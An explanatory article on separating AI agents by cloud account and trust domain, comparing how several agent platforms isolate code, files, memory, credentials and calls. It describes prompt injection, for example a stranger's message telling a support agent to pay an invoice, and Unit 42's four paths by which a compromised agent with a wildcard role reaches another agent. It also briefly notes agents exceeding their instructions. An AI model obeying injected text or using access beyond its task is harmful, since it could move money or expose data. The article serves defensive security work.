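# Separating AI agents by account and trust domain: when to do it and what it costs

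## Accounts, trust domains and what it means to isolate an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as database queries, web requests or payments. Sempf (2025), in the Amazon Web Services (AWS) guide *Foundations of agentic AI on AWS*, distinguishes agents from programs that merely execute instructions, because agents make decisions on behalf of a user or an organisation. Agents run on a platform, the service or software that hosts them and stores their state. Agents on the same platform may share files or credentials, or be allowed to call one another. Putting them in separate accounts is one way to limit what each can do to the others.

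Suppose a company runs two agents in a single cloud account. The support agent reads messages from anyone who writes in, looks up orders and drafts replies. The finance agent reads approved invoices and can issue payments. A stranger sends a complaint about a parcel, followed by a paragraph instructing whoever reads it to pay an attached invoice. What stops the support agent from reaching the finance agent, or the payment function behind it?

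The cloud's access checks apply to principals, not job descriptions. A principal is an identity, human or machine, to which a system grants or refuses permissions. The support agent gets its permissions from an execution role, the set of permissions under which its code runs. AWS explains that on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for hosting agents, the role's permissions apply to everything the agent does. The runtime's configuration cannot narrow them for a single request, though the agent's own code can request temporary credentials with fewer rights. So if the role includes the right to invoke the payment function, the support agent holds that right even while it answers a question about a late parcel.

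Leaving the payment function off the agent's list of tools doesn't reliably stop the agent from calling it, because the agent's permissions come from its role. According to AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, any code or actor inside the agent's virtual machine can fetch the role's credentials from a local address, which is a particular concern with language models because they can write arbitrary code. A support agent that can run a script to open an attachment could also run a script that calls the payment function.

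A support agent is more likely to get the right to make payments through a wildcard permission, which covers every resource of a type instead of named ones, than through a deliberate grant. For example, a developer might write "may invoke any function in this account" when the account holds only support functions. If the finance team later adds its payment functions to the account, the support agent can invoke those too. Even the sample execution role in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* can download any container image (the packaged code of an application) in the account, including those of other agents. Roles also gain permissions over time. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* describes a common problem in which teams widen an agent's permissions whenever it hits an access-denied error, without asking whether the agent should have been attempting the action.

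A session is one run of an agent with its own working state. By default, AgentCore gives each session its own microVM, a small virtual machine with separate processor, memory and files. This keeps the stranger's conversation separate from another customer's, but both sessions run under the support agent's role. Sessions also don't always separate agents from each other. AgentCore can run agents on ordinary virtual servers in the AWS customer's own account, where several agents may share a session and therefore a server and filesystem. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* states that agents sharing a session "must be mutually trusted".

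The blast radius of the support agent is everything the agent could read, change or operate if it misbehaved or an attacker took control of it. Even with a narrow role, that includes order records and the company's outgoing replies, and the wildcard permission adds the company's money.

### The account and the trust domain

An account here means the container a provider uses to set boundaries around access, resources and billing. AWS explicitly distinguishes an account from a login, since one AWS account usually contains many user identities. The nearest equivalent is a project on Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, a workspace on Anthropic's Claude Platform and a gateway in OpenClaw, though some of these containers isolate their contents better than others.

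What makes an AWS account a firmer barrier than a role is a difference in how AWS combines permissions. Two kinds of policy matter: one on the caller (the support agent's role) and one on the resource (the payment function). Let $I$ be the set of requests that the caller's policy allows, $R$ the set that the resource's policy allows, and $D$ the set that either policy explicitly denies. Inside one account, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, an allow from either side is enough, so the permitted requests are

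$$(I \cup R) \setminus D.$$

Between accounts, AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* requires an allow from both sides:

$$(I \cap R) \setminus D.$$

(Organisation-wide policies can shrink either set further.) In the shared account, the careless wildcard on the support role is enough to let the call through, even if the payment function has no policy of its own. If the finance agent and its payment function move to a second account and the wildcard stays, the call fails, because nobody in the finance account has allowed the support role in. The stranger's invoice could then be paid by this route only if two people each made a mistake, one in each account. AWS's *Dedicated accounts structure* states, "By default, no access is allowed between accounts."

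A scoped role, an execution role that can access only the resources its own agent needs, would also have blocked the call. But the shared account keeps agents isolated only if every role is narrow and stays narrow as people add tools and functions, while separate accounts keep them isolated even if one role is too broad.

A trust domain is a group of agents, people and resources in which every member can safely reach whatever any other member reaches, even if one of them misbehaves. A stranger may be able to steer the support agent with a persuasive message, so putting it in the same trust domain as the finance agent means accepting that strangers might issue payments. Most companies would not accept that, so the case contains at least two trust domains.

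Computer security has narrower versions of this term. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *security domain* as a set of resources and the entities that may access them under a common security policy. SPIFFE, a standard for giving software verifiable identities, defines a "trust domain" as all the workloads whose identity documents can be checked against the same root keys. It recommends separate domains for environments with different security practices, such as staging and production. These definitions depend on who sets the policy or vouches for the identity, and they don't cover whether it is wise to obey a correctly identified caller. For example, the support agent can prove its identity and still be passing on a stranger's request.

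An account is something an administrator creates, while a trust domain is a judgement about what could go wrong, so the two can easily fail to match. In the opening case, one account holds two trust domains. This happens partly because companies draw account boundaries for other reasons. AWS recommends using accounts to group work by business purpose and owner, allocate costs, spread usage quotas and make it easier to sell a business unit later. A single budget is a good reason for a customer-service department to have one account, and the department might well keep a support agent and a refunds agent in it, even though sharing a budget is no evidence that the two agents can trust each other.

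One trust domain can also span several accounts. A finance team might keep its payment agent in one account and its ledger in another so that heavy reporting doesn't use up the payment agent's quotas. The two accounts form one trust domain if everyone and everything in them may safely reach the rest. IAM Access Analyzer, an AWS tool that looks for risky permissions, uses a "zone of trust" to decide which access is external. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*, the administrator can set this zone to one account or a whole organisation of accounts. The choice needs care. If the zone is the whole organisation, a policy that lets the support account into the finance account produces no external-access finding, because the tool counts both as inside.

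Trust domains can also be much smaller than accounts. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) proposes a platform that runs several agents in one confidential virtual machine (a machine whose memory the hardware shields from the cloud operator). The platform uses the processor's privilege levels to keep the agents in nested trust domains. The agents share a machine because confidential virtual machines are slow to start and resource-intensive to verify, so giving each agent its own would not work at cloud scale.

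### Four things people call isolation

Vendors and engineers use "isolated" for at least four different arrangements, and a company that buys one of them may believe it has another.

A separate conversation context is the weakest form of isolation for security, which is not its main purpose. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a main agent can start subagents to handle side tasks. Each subagent works in its own conversation and returns only its final message. In Anthropic's example, a research subagent can read dozens of files without filling up the main conversation. But according to Anthropic's documentation, a subagent by default inherits most of the main agent's tools and starts in the same working directory, and the built-in kinds also inherit its permission rules. A developer can restrict the tools, but a separate context does not itself limit what they can access. It also does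 not prevent the subagent from influencing the main agent, which reads the final message and may act on it. Claude Code scans that message for text that resembles instructions and neutralizes imitations of its own control tags, but it never removes or rewords what the subagent wrote.

A separate execution environment is a physical or virtual machine that runs only one agent's code, such as the microVM in the support-agent case. Code in one microVM cannot read the memory or files of another. However, this separation does not restrict what an agent can do with the credentials inside its machine, so a support agent can still make a payment if its role allows payments. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* accordingly makes the customer responsible for permissions and for preventing malicious instructions.

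With separate identity and permissions, each agent runs under its own role. AWS defines five levels of maturity for managing agent permissions and places dedicated roles for each agent at the second, where it notes that drift is common. Separate roles also let an investigator tell from the logs which agent did what. However, within one account, an overly broad grant on either an agent's role or a resource is enough to undo the separation between the agents.

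A separate account has its own quotas and its own bill, and access between it and another account requires consent from both sides. Two agents inside the new account can still share a role, a machine or a conversation. If the company deliberately opens a path between the accounts, the separation doesn't stop anything sent along that path, including a stranger's text.

### Where the practice comes from

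Separating workloads by account predates today's agents. In March 2022, AWS's *SEC01-BP01 Separate workloads using accounts* (2022) strongly recommended it for keeping production systems away from development and testing. It recommended the same for workloads whose data differ in sensitivity under outside rules such as PCI-DSS, the security standard for payment cards, or HIPAA, the US law on health data. An undated version of the page, AWS's *SEC01-BP01 Separate workloads using accounts*, is broader. It lists putting unrelated workloads with different data sensitivity in the same account as a mistake, and it rates the risk of ignoring the advice as high. The support and finance agents fit that description, though it doesn't mention AI.

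The reasons AWS gives in its guidance on multiple accounts are mostly about containment. If an application fails, someone misconfigures it or an attacker gets in, the account boundary can reduce or eliminate the effect on workloads in other accounts. Keeping a sensitive data store in its own account also reduces the number of people and processes that can access it. Other reasons are administrative. AWS says it is far easier to show an auditor a single account containing all the card-payment systems than to trace those systems through a mixed one, and that accounts are the only true way to separate costs at the billing level. AWS sells these accounts and gives no figures on incidents avoided, but its argument rests on how accounts work, and the two-sided permission check is a real mechanism.

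### What agents add

Agents take instructions from text they read. An ordinary support application stores a stranger's message as data and, barring a bug, never executes it. A language model doesn't separate data from instructions in this way. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. In a prompt injection attack, a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply. In SQL injection, hostile input becomes a database command, which developers can prevent by passing the input in a form that the database never treats as a command. David C sees no equivalent for language models, because a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and doubts that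 there will ever be a complete fix.

The practical advice is to assume that injection will sometimes work and to limit what it can achieve. At worst, a successful injection does whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Anyone with an email address can write to the support agent, so under this rule it should have no more privileges than a stranger, however carefully the company's staff built it.

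Agents also choose their own actions. *Securing Multi-Agent Agentic AI Systems With Design Principles and Prioritization Framework* (Medgyessy, 2026) notes that older models of authentication and authorisation assume predictable requests, whereas an agent decides as it runs which tools to invoke and which data to use. This makes an unused permission riskier. If a conventional support application is mistakenly given the right to call the payment function, that right may go unused for years, because none of the application's code makes the call. An attacker would have to find a flaw that lets them run their own code. If an agent with a general-purpose tool has the same right, a sentence planted in text it reads may be enough to trigger a payment. The agent might even make the payment without an attacker, if it decides that paying the invoice is the quickest way to settle a complaint.

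AWS has since addressed this situation in *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents*, which says that each affected agent in a flat network has a direct path to all the others, and that it is a mistake to trust an agent implicitly because it is internal. AWS recommends sorting agents into public, internal and privileged zones, separating the zones by network and by permissions, and having each agent verify who is calling it. The steps do not include separate accounts, so a company could follow the advice in full and still keep its support and finance agents in one account. The finance agent's safety would then depend on every relevant policy in that account staying correct.

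## What agent platforms separate and what they leave shared

How much depends on those policies varies by platform. Platforms enforce some boundaries regardless of configuration, but customers have to build others themselves. Vendors usually document the difference, but seldom in one place. For example, an overview may describe agents as isolated while a setup guide mentions that all agents in a project share a file store. In *Managed Agent Platforms*, Levi (2026) compared the public documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and concluded that their security boundaries "are not the same shape". Levi asked what an agent can reach, whose authority it uses and what evidence it leaves behind. These questions apply to any platform, but readers need to break them into narrower ones to answer them from a manual.

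### Reading a platform's documentation

The unit of isolation is the smallest container that a platform undertakes to keep apart from others of its kind. Most platforms have several. One may separate running code by session, files by project and credentials by workspace, so a reader has to look for the unit separately for each thing that agents could share:

1. Does any other agent's code run on the same machine, and does the vendor treat whatever lies between them as a security boundary?
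2. Who else can read or change the files an agent saves, during the session and after it?
3. Which agents can read conversation history or stored memories, and which can write to them?
4. Which credentials can code in the agent's environment use, and who can attach those credentials to a new agent?
5. Which agents can call or message this one if nobody has deliberately allowed it?
6. Can an investigator tell from the logs which agent acted, and can an agent read or alter those logs?

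For each boundary, it also matters whether the platform or the customer enforces it. The wording of the platform's documentation often makes this clear. "Agents in one project cannot access resources from another" means the platform enforces the boundary. "You are responsible for" and "must be mutually trusted" mean the customer has to, and nothing will fail visibly if the customer forgets. Sometimes the platform enforces a setting that the customer has to choose first. The default matters most in those cases, because it's what a hurried team will get.

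It also helps to record the exact product variant and the date, because one product name can cover two quite different designs, as with AgentCore, and a vendor can change what it separates within months, as Microsoft has. Documentation describes only what a vendor undertakes to do, so testing is needed to find out whether the boundary holds.

### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

When a session on AgentCore's default compute type ends, AWS terminates its microVM and sanitizes the memory. Each microVM contains a small server program that manages the session. Agent code that reaches this program may be able to open a shell or disrupt the session, but only its own. There is much less protection inside the microVM. If the customer attaches a persistent filesystem, AgentCore stores file permissions but does not enforce them, because the agent is the machine's only user. Marking a file read-only therefore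 does not protect it from the agent.

The session is also the unit of isolation on Instances, the compute type that uses ordinary virtual servers. Agents that share a session run either in containers (packages that give a program its own view of the system) or as plain processes. AWS doesn't consider either a security boundary, so it requires these agents to trust one another.

As in a microVM, code on the server can read the role credentials available to it. With no security boundary between the agents, a cautious customer should assume that each can get hold of the others' credentials. If $P_1, \dots, P_n$ are the sets of actions that the agents' roles allow, the blast radius of any one agent is then at least

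$$P_1 \cup P_2 \cup \dots \cup P_n,$$

and carefully scoping one agent's role does little good if its neighbour has a broad one.

AWS recommends separate sessions for agents that don't trust each other, but it doesn't call for separate accounts. The support and finance agents would then run on two servers with two disks, which completely solves the shared-machine problem that Instances introduced. Both servers would still be in one account, though, and a wildcard on the support agent's role would still cover the payment function, as it did before Instances.

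#### Why a session ID does not prove who is calling

Sessions raise a separate problem when one agent serves many people. Suppose the backend of the support agent's website calls AgentCore under a single role for every customer. Each request carries a session ID so that a customer's second message reaches the same machine as the first. According to AWS, AgentCore checks that the caller may invoke the agent and that the ID has a valid format, but it doesn't check that the session belongs to the caller.

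If the backend forwards whatever ID the browser sends, a logged-in customer who obtains somebody else's ID can send a message into that person's session. AgentCore accepts the request because it is valid and comes from an authorized backend, then routes it to a microVM that may hold another customer's conversation and files. Isolation between microVMs doesn't prevent this, because the request itself goes to the wrong one. Both compute types have this gap.

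AWS offers two remedies. In the first, the backend keeps its own record of which sessions belong to which user and works out the ID from the user's login, never accepting it from the browser. In the second, each user, or each group of users belonging to one tenant, gets a separate principal for calling AgentCore. AWS calls the second remedy the strongest control and recommends it for high-security deployments because a principal can invoke only the runtimes (deployed agents) that its policy allows.

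AgentCore authorizes a call against the runtime, not the session. Even with separate principals, if two tenants can both invoke the same runtime, AWS describes nothing that would stop one from supplying the other's session ID. AWS advises customers to watch their logs for a principal entering a session that a different principal created. Separate principals help most when each can invoke only its own tenant's runtime. If tenants share a runtime, the backend still has to match sessions to users.

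#### Calls, memory and logs

On AgentCore, one agent calls another by invoking its runtime, and the platform checks the caller's permissions each time. The customer decides how narrow those permissions are. AWS's command-line tool generates policies that grant broad access for development and testing, so AWS warns against using them in production. Long-term memory is a separate service that agents reach through their roles, so a fresh microVM does not by itself keep one agent out of another's memories. The next section describes attacks by researchers at the security group Unit 42 on agents on both AgentCore and Google's Vertex AI.

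The logs are fairly good for an investigation. AWS's audit service, CloudTrail, records who made each call, when, and from which network address. On Instances, the same entry includes both the principal and the session ID. But if one principal calls on behalf of every user, the entry identifies only the backend, and the company needs its own records to identify the user.

### Claude Managed Agents

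Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's hosted service for running Claude as an agent. Customers define agents through an API and then start sessions. According to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, each session gets a fresh Linux container and shares no filesystem state with other sessions, even when they use the same environment settings. In spring 2026, the security company Pluto Security created agents on the service and tested its network controls from inside. It removed the proxy settings, tried raw network connections and tried to reach the cloud's internal credentials address. The controls blocked every attempt.

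#### Several agents in one session

When a session contains more than one agent, they all share the sandbox, the filesystem and the credentials attached to the session, according to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, which covers an October 2026 version of the feature. Each agent keeps its own conversation history and uses the tools in its own definition. Those tools can include Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which give agents access to outside services.

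Suppose a company puts its support and finance agents in one session so that they can settle refunds together, and only the finance agent's definition includes the payment server. The support agent cannot call that server directly, but it can save a forged invoice in the folder where the finance agent looks for approved ones. Restricting each agent's tools does not prevent this, because the agents share files.

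By default, the main agent can create agents beyond those the customer lists. Anthropic calls these inline agents. An inline agent has the main agent's tools and MCP servers, and the customer can't restrict it to fewer. If the finance agent leads the session and creates an inline agent to read incoming mail, that agent can call the payment server too. To allow only agents with their own definitions, the customer must turn inline agents off separately for direct delegation and for workflows (programs that the agent writes to run many agents in the background).

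This also affects existing customers. Under the older configuration type, an agent could delegate only to listed agents. If a customer moves to the October type and leaves out the new settings, inline agents and workflows are switched on.

#### Credentials and memory

Anthropic keeps credentials for outside services in vaults, which the customer attaches when starting a session. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes how the platform hides these credentials from the agent. When the agent connects to an MCP server, the platform adds the credential. For a credential in an environment variable, the container holds only a placeholder, which the platform replaces with the real value as a request leaves for an approved host.

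This makes the secret hard to steal, but an injected instruction can still make the agent send a request with the credential attached. In a session with several agents, environment variables look weaker than MCP credentials. An agent can use an MCP credential only if its definition includes the right MCP server, but an environment variable's placeholder sits in a container that all the agents share, so any agent that can run shell commands could presumably send it to an approved host.

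Memory can also connect sessions that the platform otherwise keeps apart. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes memory stores, which are collections of text documents that belong to a workspace. The customer attaches a store to sessions as a folder. Access is read-write unless the customer chooses read-only, and changes sync across all sessions that use the store. Suppose the support and finance agents run in separate sessions but share a read-write store. A stranger who persuades the support agent to record that "invoices from this supplier need no approval" has left a note where the finance agent will look for guidance. Attaching the store to the support agent's session as read-only would prevent this, because the platform then rejects writes at the filesystem level. The platform also keeps a version history showing which session made each change, which would help trace the note.

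#### What a workspace key can reach

In April 2026, Pluto Security reported that a single Anthropic API key gave access to every agent, session and event log in its workspace, with no way to limit a key to one agent. The company has since changed how it issues credentials, so the finding needs checking against Anthropic's autumn documentation.

Anthropic's *WIF reference*, as of November 2026, lists the levels of access that a short-lived token can have. The ordinary developer level covers all managed agents and their sessions in the workspace, the same access that a workspace API key has. Anthropic says it does not divide access further by resource, or between reading and writing.

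Several controls are better than Pluto's summary suggests. A program that only needs to send prompts to Claude can use an inference-only token, which cannot open sessions. According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, new keys can belong to a named person or to a service account (an identity for a program), and they stop working when the organisation removes that person or account. Older workspace keys belong to nobody and keep working after their creator leaves. Tying a key to an identity makes it easier to trace and retire, but doesn't reduce the number of agents it can reach.

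Pluto also found no role-based access control. Anthropic's *Workspaces* does list roles, including a Limited Developer who cannot open or start agent sessions in the web console. But the same person can create an API key and use the API, where the restriction does not apply, so the role does almost nothing to hide one team's sessions from another.

Customers who buy the service through AWS get finer control over actions. AWS defines 58 separate permissions for its version of the Claude Platform, so an administrator can let a program read sessions without letting it create vaults or delete anything. The smallest resource a policy can specify is still the workspace, so a program with permission to read sessions can read every session in that workspace, including the finance agent's.

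The workspace is therefore the unit of isolation against anyone who holds an API key. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that anyone with an API key for a workspace can attach that workspace's vaults to a new session. If the support and finance teams share a workspace, an attacker with a leaked key from the support team could start a session with the finance team's payment credential, without going through the finance agent.

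The platform enforces the boundary between workspaces, since each request runs in exactly one workspace and can reach only what is there. But some keys aren't tied to a workspace and can work in any that their owner has access to. Every service account also belongs automatically to the organisation's default workspace, according to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*. The default workspace is therefore a poor place for a finance agent, because a service account key that isn't tied to a workspace can reach the agent even if the key was issued for another purpose.

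The session's event log sits outside the container, and Pluto found that a compromised container could not tamper with it. However, someone with API access can delete a session along with its log. Archiving the session keeps the log.

If the customer runs the containers on its own servers, Anthropic's *Security model* makes the customer responsible for hardening the container image and restricting outgoing network traffic. Anthropic still secures the sessions and the separation between its customers.

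### Microsoft Foundry

In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building and running agents, the most important boundary is the project. The December 2025 version of Microsoft's *Set up your environment* calls projects "currently the unit of sharing and isolation". It says all agents in a project share file storage, conversation history and search indexes, and cannot reach another project's resources. A support agent and a finance agent in one project would therefore share past conversations, including those in which strangers wrote whatever they liked.

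In Foundry's basic setup, Microsoft keeps the data in storage that it manages. In the standard setup, files, conversations and indexes go into the customer's own Azure storage and databases. This gives the customer more control, but the customer also has to check who has direct rights to the underlying database, since anyone who does may be able to read conversations without going through Foundry.

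#### From a project identity to an agent identity

Foundry used to assign identities by project as well. All unpublished agents in a project shared one identity in Entra, Microsoft's directory of users and programs, so if a developer gave that identity access to a storage account for one agent, the others had access too. Microsoft said this was simpler to administer during early experiments, but advised customers to treat the shared identity as "a broader blast radius". An agent received its own identity only when somebody published it, and an administrator then had to grant its permissions again.

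Microsoft has since reversed the default. According to Microsoft's *Migrate from agent applications to the new agent endpoint and publishing experience*, each new agent gets its own Entra identity from the start. Older agents keep the shared one and can't yet be upgraded in place, so the customer has to create a new agent from the same definition and assign permissions to its new identity. An administrator can find the older agents by querying each agent's details and looking for an empty identity field. A Foundry project that has existed for a year may well contain both kinds, so some of its agents may still share an identity.

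An agent with its own identity doesn't always use it. In describing the earlier design, Microsoft noted that only some tools accept an agent's identity, while others rely on keys or a user's login, and some can still authenticate with the project's own identity. So two agents with different identities could reach a database through the same shared connection, and the database couldn't tell them apart. Readers can check for this in the connection settings.

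The new design may also widen callers' access to agents. Previously, a customer could give an outside program a role on a single published application. Microsoft now tells customers to assign such roles on the whole project. A program that needs to talk to the support agent would then hold a role on the project that also contains the finance agent, which is a good reason to put the two agents in separate projects.

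#### What agents in a project still share

Microsoft has also strengthened the separation of running code. In April 2026 it announced hosted agents, which give each session a dedicated sandbox with a persistent filesystem and each agent its own identity (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft describes the boundary as hypervisor isolation, the kind that separates virtual machines, and calls it unsafe for several sessions to share a container.

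The sandbox's disk is separate from the project's file storage, so agents in a project may still share files. The disk holds what the agent's code writes as it runs, and the project's storage holds uploaded files, saved conversations and the indexes that agents search. Microsoft says the migration changes identities, endpoints and publishing, and lists no change to storage. The December 2025 statement is old for a product that changes this fast, but later announcements don't contradict it. Until a test shows otherwise, a customer should assume that agents in one project can still read each other's stored conversations, even if the agents have separate identities.

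### Google's agent runtime

Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes similar isolated Linux sandboxes, in which agents run shell commands and read and write files. The filesystem persists from one turn of a conversation to the next. Network access appears to be off by default, but the documentation is confusing on this point. The networking entry begins "Network isolation: Disabled by default", which literally means that the sandbox is open to the internet. The next sentence, however, explains that a customer can let the agent out by declaring a list of permitted addresses. Anyone relying on this default should test it by trying a connection from inside the sandbox.

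An agent's permissions elsewhere in Google Cloud depend on the identity it runs under, not on its sandbox. The customer can leave an agent on a default service identity or give it its own. If the support and finance agents both run under the default, the support agent also gets every permission the finance agent needs, and the audit log shows the same name for both. If each has its own identity, the administrator can give only the finance agent access to the payment system. Foundry customers faced the same choice before Microsoft changed its default.

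### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is agent software that people run on their own computers or servers. Its agents can execute shell commands, read and write files and exchange messages through chat services. A central program, the gateway, authenticates callers, applies policy and directs messages to agents. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the software supports only one trust boundary per gateway, meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. People who might attack one another need separate gateways, preferably under separate operating-system users or on separate machines.

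Inside a gateway, OpenClaw leaves almost everything open by default. Any agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can list, read and search every other agent's sessions, including transcripts of other users' conversations, and can send messages to those sessions. An operator can put an agent in a sandbox, which by default limits it to its own session and those it has started. But agents outside the sandbox can still read the sandboxed agent's transcripts. For example, an unsandboxed finance agent can read a sandboxed support agent's sessions, including anything a stranger has written there.

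Two OpenClaw settings limit access between agents. One controls which sessions an agent can see, and can limit the agent to its own sessions. The other controls messages between agents, which the operator can switch off or allow only between named pairs. OpenClaw's maintainers recommend these settings when agents with different levels of trust share a gateway, and separate gateways for hostile users. The session key, like AgentCore's session ID, only routes a message to the right conversation and doesn't verify the sender's identity.

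Security researchers have evidently reported the open defaults as a flaw, since the maintainers list them among the common findings that they close without action. The maintainers define a gateway as shared by people who already trust each other. They count a finding as a vulnerability only if it bypasses a boundary that the software is meant to enforce, and OpenClaw isn't meant to enforce one between agents on the same gateway. An agent that reads another's transcripts therefore gains nothing that its operator meant to withhold. The maintainers also reject reports that show only a successful prompt injection, with no bypass of a policy, login or sandbox. They expect people to manipulate the model and tell operators to limit the damage in advance. The built-in audit likewise lists the ordinary defaults for several agents as information, and warns only when it finds signs that the gateway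 serves people who don't trust each other.

The argument holds as long as the operator knows the premise, but it is weaker as a defence of the default. Someone who sets up a private assistant and later adds a second agent to answer the public has changed who can influence the gateway, perhaps without realising that the two agents can read each other's sessions. Under OpenClaw's own rule, everyone who can message an agent shares that agent's authority to use tools. With the default settings, a member of the public may therefore be able to persuade the second agent to search the first one's transcripts. OpenClaw's maintainers would be right that their documentation rules out this deployment, but the owner's transcripts would still have been exposed.

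### The platforms compared

The table gives the unit of isolation for each kind of resource. "Platform" means the vendor's system enforces the boundary, and "customer" means the boundary depends on the customer's configuration. A dash means that no boundary is established here.

| | AgentCore | Claude Managed Agents | Microsoft Foundry | Google's agent runtime | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
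| Running code | Session: a microVM, or a whole server on Instances (platform) | Session (platform) | Session, for hosted agents (platform) | Sandbox (platform) | Gateway, if it has its own user or machine (customer) |
| Files | Session; agents on one Instances server share a disk | Session; all agents in it share files | Project for stored files; session for a hosted agent's disk (platform) | Sandbox; files persist between turns (platform) | Gateway, if it has its own user or machine (customer) |
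| History and memory | Long-term memory: whatever the role allows (customer) | History: agent. Memory stores: every session that attaches them (customer) | Project (platform) | – | Gateway by default; the operator can narrow it (customer) |
| Credentials | Execution role (customer); any code on the machine can read them | Session for use; workspace for attaching them (platform) | Agent if new, project if legacy; some tools use shared connections | Agent, or shared under a default identity (customer) | Gateway |
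| Calls between agents | Whatever the caller's role allows (customer) | Session: listed agents, plus inline agents by default | Callers get roles on the project (customer) | – | Open across the gateway by default (customer) |
| Logs | Show principal; on Instances, also session ID | One log per session; a developer-level key reads all in the workspace | Distinguish agents only if they have separate identities | Distinguish agents only if they have separate identities | Unsandboxed agents can read all transcripts by default |
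| Sources and dates | AWS on microVMs and AWS on Instances, both undated | Anthropic on sessions, October 2026 or later; Anthropic on access, November 2026; Pluto Security, April 2026 | Microsoft on storage, December 2025; Microsoft on sandboxes, April 2026; Microsoft on identity, undated | Google Cloud on sandboxes, undated | OpenClaw, undated |

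## How one agent reaches the others in a shared account

Whether one AgentCore agent can reach another depends mostly on how their roles were written, sometimes by a setup tool. *Cracks in the Bedrock*, published in April 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines the roles that one such tool created. Unit 42 assumed that an attacker already controlled one agent and looked at what else in the account the attacker could reach.

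The AgentCore starter toolkit is a command-line program from AWS that deploys a developer's code as an agent. It sets up the runtime, a memory store, a repository for the container image and an execution role. According to AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, the toolkit creates the role whenever the developer doesn't name an existing one, and it derives part of the role's name from the agent's name. Two agents deployed this way therefore have different roles, but Unit 42 found that each role covered every resource of several types in the account, so the separate roles did little to isolate the agents from each other.

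### Four paths between agents

Suppose the toolkit deployed both the support agent and the finance agent, and an attacker has taken control of the support agent. Unit 42 found wildcard permissions for container images, memory stores, code interpreters and runtimes, and each gives the attacker a different way to reach the finance agent.

The support agent's role can download any container image in the account, including those of other agents and unrelated applications. Unit 42 used one agent's role to log in to the account's image registry, then downloaded a second agent's image and browsed its files. An image can contain source code, configuration and any passwords that a developer left there. The stranger could read how the finance agent checks invoices, then submit a false one designed to pass those checks.

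The role can also read and write every memory store in the account. These stores hold agents' conversation history and longer-term facts. A request must include the store's identifier, which is hard to guess because it ends in a string of random characters, but Unit 42 found the identifier in a text file inside the image it had downloaded. With both the image and memory permissions, an attacker could therefore copy another agent's conversations or plant false ones. Removing the identifier from the image would block this route, but an attacker with the role could still open the store after finding the identifier elsewhere.

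A code interpreter is a sandbox where an agent can run code it has written. On AgentCore, each interpreter can have its own role, and the code runs with that role's permissions instead of the agent's. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* adds that interpreters are separate resources, which anyone with the right permission can invoke without going through an agent. The wildcard gives the support agent that permission for every interpreter in the account. If the finance team has an interpreter that can read the ledger, the stranger can run code in it to read the ledger.

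AWS's guidance on credentials has a rule that would prevent this: a resource's role should have no more privileges than the users who can invoke it. Let $P_k$ be the set of actions that interpreter $k$'s role allows, $A_k$ the set of agents that can invoke it, and $P_a$ the set of actions that agent $a$'s own role allows. For agents, the rule then requires

$$P_k \subseteq \bigcap_{a \in A_k} P_a.$$

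The wildcard puts every agent in the account into $A_k$. To satisfy the rule, each interpreter could do only what every agent in the account can do by itself, so the finance team's interpreter would have to lose its access to the ledger.

Finally, the role can invoke every agent runtime in the account. The support agent can send the finance agent a message asking it to pay an invoice, and the finance agent will handle the message with its own tools and permissions. This path is less certain than the others, such as downloading an image or reading a memory store, because the finance agent's model may refuse the request or its code may reject it.

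Agents have also exceeded their instructions with no attacker involved, as OpenAI disclosed about its own agents in 2026. Such an agent can reach whatever its role allows, which by the toolkit's default includes every other AgentCore agent in the account.

### What AWS did about it

Unit 42 reported its findings to AWS on 17 November 2025. AWS replied the next day that it was investigating, asked for more detail in mid-December and sent clarifications on 28 January 2026. It told Unit 42 that the generated roles have "a flat permission structure" and "should never be used in a production system". It also added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing.

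This advice is sound, but AWS published it only after Unit 42's report, and it does not narrow the roles customers already have. AWS had presented automatic role creation as a benefit, with one command setting up everything a developer needs. It now recommends a newer tool, the AgentCore CLI, but tells customers not to use that tool's generated policies in production either. Administrators can find the old roles easily because their names begin with "AmazonBedrockAgentCoreSDKRuntime".

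SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* points out that the default role has no CVE, the public reference number that a software vulnerability normally gets. A company that reviews its agents only when a CVE appears could easily have missed it.

AWS did issue a CVE for a different fault in the same toolkit. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026), versions before 0.1.13 failed to verify who owned a storage bucket, which could let a remote attacker insert code while the toolkit was building an agent. That code would then run inside the agent, giving the attacker the foothold that Unit 42 assumed, without the need to manipulate a language model. If the agent also had the toolkit's default role, the attacker could then reach the other agents. Putting the agent in its own account would limit what the code could reach, but would not keep the code out, because it enters during the build.

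### A reproduction with two agents

Unit 42 demonstrated the image path and described how it led to the memory path, but it inferred the interpreter and invocation paths from the permissions. *AgentCore or AgentSore* (Torkura, 2026) runs all four in a simulated attack. Torkura co-founded Mitigant, which sells such simulations for testing cloud defences. The simulation creates two agents in one AWS account, gives the attacking agent the toolkit's wildcard role, and runs the four paths in order against the other agent. The attack takes less than a minute of the roughly four-minute exercise, and AWS spends most of the time setting up the agents.

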